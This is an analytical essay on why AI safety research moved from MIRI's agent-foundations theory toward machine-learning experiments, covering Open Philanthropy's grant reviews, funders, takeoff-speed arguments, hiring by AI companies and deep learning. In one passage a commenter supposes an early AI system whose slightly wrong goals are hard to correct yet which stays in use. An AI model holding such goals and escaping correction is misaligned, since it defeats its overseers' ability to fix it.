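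Newcomers may have chosen experiments because they expected a slow takeoff. A simpler explanation for the academics who took FLI's money is that they already worked on machine learning and applied for grants to do more of it. A computer scientist who had spent ten years on verification could propose another verification project without a theory of takeoff.

New people may also have changed the field's average opinion. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that some of the apparent change in arguments came from a change in who counted as a member. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was that bad people would misuse AI, but they weren't counted as part of the community until later. If so, growth caused some of the change in beliefs, rather than the reverse. It can't have caused all of it, because the 69 per cent in the 2020 survey were describing changes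 in their own estimates.

### Why Open Philanthropy held back from MIRI

Open Philanthropy wrote down its reasons for giving MIRI only $500,000 in 2016, after considering a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. It had asked MIRI for five recent results that MIRI considered particularly good. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about systems like itself. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) took part in the review, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent around 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

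The reviewers found most of MIRI's work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy thought safety research would work best alongside the most advanced AI research, so it was concerned that only one person at MIRI, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning. Its account also discusses MIRI's budget and manners, but it does not mention takeoff speed.

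The review may not have been a neutral test of theory. All four advisers had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other people, so they had their own agenda. Open Philanthropy had also asked for results that favoured newer staff. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that even if it had made real progress, people were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Still, the outside academics had no stake in *Concrete Problems*, and they weren't much more enthusiastic than the advisers, except for the one who reviewed a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar and found it technically impressive.

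Open Philanthropy's doubts were enough to affect the balance. The bigger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Adding five people to the 23 in the field at the end of 2016 would have raised MIRI's share from 30 to 43 per cent. If all five had worked on agent foundations, that programme's share would have doubled from 15 to 30 per cent. Hiring takes time, so MIRI might not have reached these figures until 2017.

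The effect did not last long. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, more than double its previous yearly support and close to the amount it had earlier rejected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change partly to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like a special endorsement. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a better case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

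Dewey explained his doubts more fully in 2017, giving reasons unrelated to the speed of takeoff. He thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research took place, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for the other research. He noted that few AI researchers supported the agenda, and he thought it more promising to train systems to reason from human examples and feedback. He also doubted that the mathematics would apply to the first advanced systems, especially if they arrived soon and resembled existing ones.

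The 2018 essays do not appear to have changed Open Philanthropy's view of theory. When it next made a grant to MIRI, in 2019, it wrote that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and individual members may have had other reasons. But takeoff speed was not part of the explanations that Open Philanthropy, the organisation with the most influence over the field's budget, gave in 2016, 2017 and 2019.

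### Researchers who don't fit the pattern

Christiano is the clearest counterexample to the idea that takeoff expectations decided what people worked on, with fast takeoff leading them to theory and slow takeoff to experiments. He wrote the best-known essay arguing for slow takeoff, yet in 2016 he was the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had been thinking about the subject longest and understood it better. His Alignment Research Center also began with theory.

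Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff throughout, yet from 2017 he worked mainly on MIRI's new software projects. He is a weaker counterexample than Christiano to a link between takeoff expectations and the choice of theory or empirical work, because those projects did not study existing machine learning systems. MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda comes closer to being a counterexample, since someone can expect advanced AI to resemble existing machine learning whether they expect a fast or slow takeoff.

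Some problems in agent foundations also have little to do with takeoff. One commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* pointed out that an early concern was whether a system that rewrites itself will keep its values and can trust the result. This is MIRI's problem of trusting a successor, and it arises even if the rewriting takes decades. The same commenter noted that some newer worries involve speed. In an arms race, for example, countries hurry because they expect a sudden jump in capability to benefit whoever reaches it first.

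Another commenter, who worked on alignment, doubted that slow takeoff would make the problem easy. People might discover that an early system has slightly wrong goals, but fixing it might be hard, and the system might be useful enough that they keep it running anyway. The commenter's main motivation was that AI would have a very large effect and that it was worth trying to make that effect a good one.

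Funders also had a reason to support theory even if they thought its assumptions were wrong. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of Dewey's assessment, quotes a 2017 blog post by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. She argued that a research programme is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable set of assumptions that nobody else is exploring, and gave MIRI as her example. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly when it decided to fund MIRI in 2016. On this view, if fewer people expected fast takeoff, the case for funding the few who still planned for it could become stronger.

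A change in belief also has to be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a year of theory is worth 3 if takeoff is fast and 1 if it is slow, while a year of experiments is worth 1 if takeoff is fast and 2 if it is slow. If p is the probability of fast takeoff, then

value of theory = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

value of experiments = 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

The two are equal when p is one in three. With these invented values, someone who lowers p from 80 to 40 per cent should still do theory, despite the large change in their view. Christiano's estimate of about one in three would leave him indifferent. So even if all of the 69 per cent in the 2020 survey had lost confidence in fast takeoff itself, we could not tell how many of them had a reason to change their research.

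In an online exchange in 2018, however, one defender of agent foundations did tie the urgency of the work to takeoff. This person argued that if the first advanced AI did not improve explosively, people could agree to solve the theoretical problems before building one that did, perhaps with the first system's help, so nobody would need to solve them now. Assuming that countries cooperated on AI, the defender put the chance of such an agreement at 50 per cent, or about 80 per cent if takeoff was much slower. On those estimates, a much slower takeoff would lower the chance that the theory was needed early from 50 to about 20 per cent. A researcher who reasoned this way would have much less reason to work on agent foundations after coming to expect a slow takeoff. But the defender was explaining why they still wanted to do the work, and the readers who praised Christiano's essay described changes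 in their opinions and conversations, not in their jobs.

### Other explanations

A handful of donors and advisers could move the balance without any general change in opinion. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that Amodei helped its programme officer review first-round applications for FLI's 2015 grants. Open Philanthropy then supplied about a sixth of the money, because FLI would otherwise have had to reject several promising proposals. A year later Amodei was one of the four advisers on MIRI. His views therefore had some influence on both the money that brought academics into the field and the decision to limit MIRI's growth.

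But donors did not all change their giving in the same way. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders and notes that 2015 seems to have been the last year in which Thiel gave. Tallinn's grantmaking rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, largely because the cryptocurrency Ethereum had gained so much in value. MIRI's biggest gifts that year also came in cryptocurrency. Large donations explain well when particular groups grew, but they explain a decline in theory poorly, since large donors gave theorists more money in 2021 than ever before.

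Easier academic publication probably had little effect at first. In 2016 Karnofsky thought the culture of AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to work on long-term risks, although many strong academics had applied for FLI's grants. Open Philanthropy believed some researchers avoided the subject because they feared being associated with MIRI. The largest machine learning conferences accepted very few safety papers in 2019 but about five times as many in 2022, so easier publication may have helped attract students after 2020, but it can't explain the growth of 2015 to 2017.

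Hiring by AI companies fits both periods better. Farquhar estimated that companies paid for about 55 per cent of the technical safety work outside MIRI in 2016. That is probably too high, but company teams were much larger by 2022. AI companies can offer safety researchers machine learning systems, the computers to run them and a good salary. They have much more use for experiments than for a theory of ideal reasoners. Researchers could accept these offers without changing their minds about takeoff, and some continued to do theory after they moved.

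Beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive also mattered, separately from beliefs about takeoff, which concern how quickly it would improve afterwards. Karnofsky had once given significant weight to the argument that technical research was premature, since advanced AI might be so different from existing systems that nothing learned from them would apply. By 2016 he thought transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. If it came that soon, it would be more likely to resemble existing systems. The old objection had applied most strongly to experiments on current systems, because mathematics about any possible reasoner doesn't depend on how people build the machine. Dropping the objection therefore made experiments look better relative to theory.

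This is the clearest case of a funder describing a change of mind about timelines that favoured machine learning research. Karnofsky's second reason was that he had learned about more technical problems people could usefully work on straight away, including theoretical as well as experimental ones. It is harder to show that timelines shortened across the field before 2022. *Timeline of AI safety* places the general rise in people's estimates after the release of ChatGPT, when the balance had already shifted.

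Expectations about takeoff are also hard to separate from expectations about timelines. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress beforehand, because weaker systems would transform the economy before anyone built the most powerful ones. Someone who accepts this should expect important AI systems sooner. That person might start running experiments because they expect a slow takeoff, because they expect useful systems soon, or both.

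Deep learning's success is the best-supported explanation. It came early enough to affect the first shift, and people cited it among their reasons. Open Philanthropy's advisers named it when explaining why MIRI's theory was unlikely to help, and MIRI started its second agenda because advanced AI might resemble existing machine learning. Deep learning also made experiments more practical, first with systems like the backflipping robot and later with language models.

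Progress in language models could also explain why beliefs about takeoff and the choice of research changed together after 2020. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, each a more capable version of the model before it. A series of releases like this makes gradual progress easier to believe in and gives researchers models to experiment on. Researchers could have come to expect a slower takeoff and started running experiments without either change causing the other.
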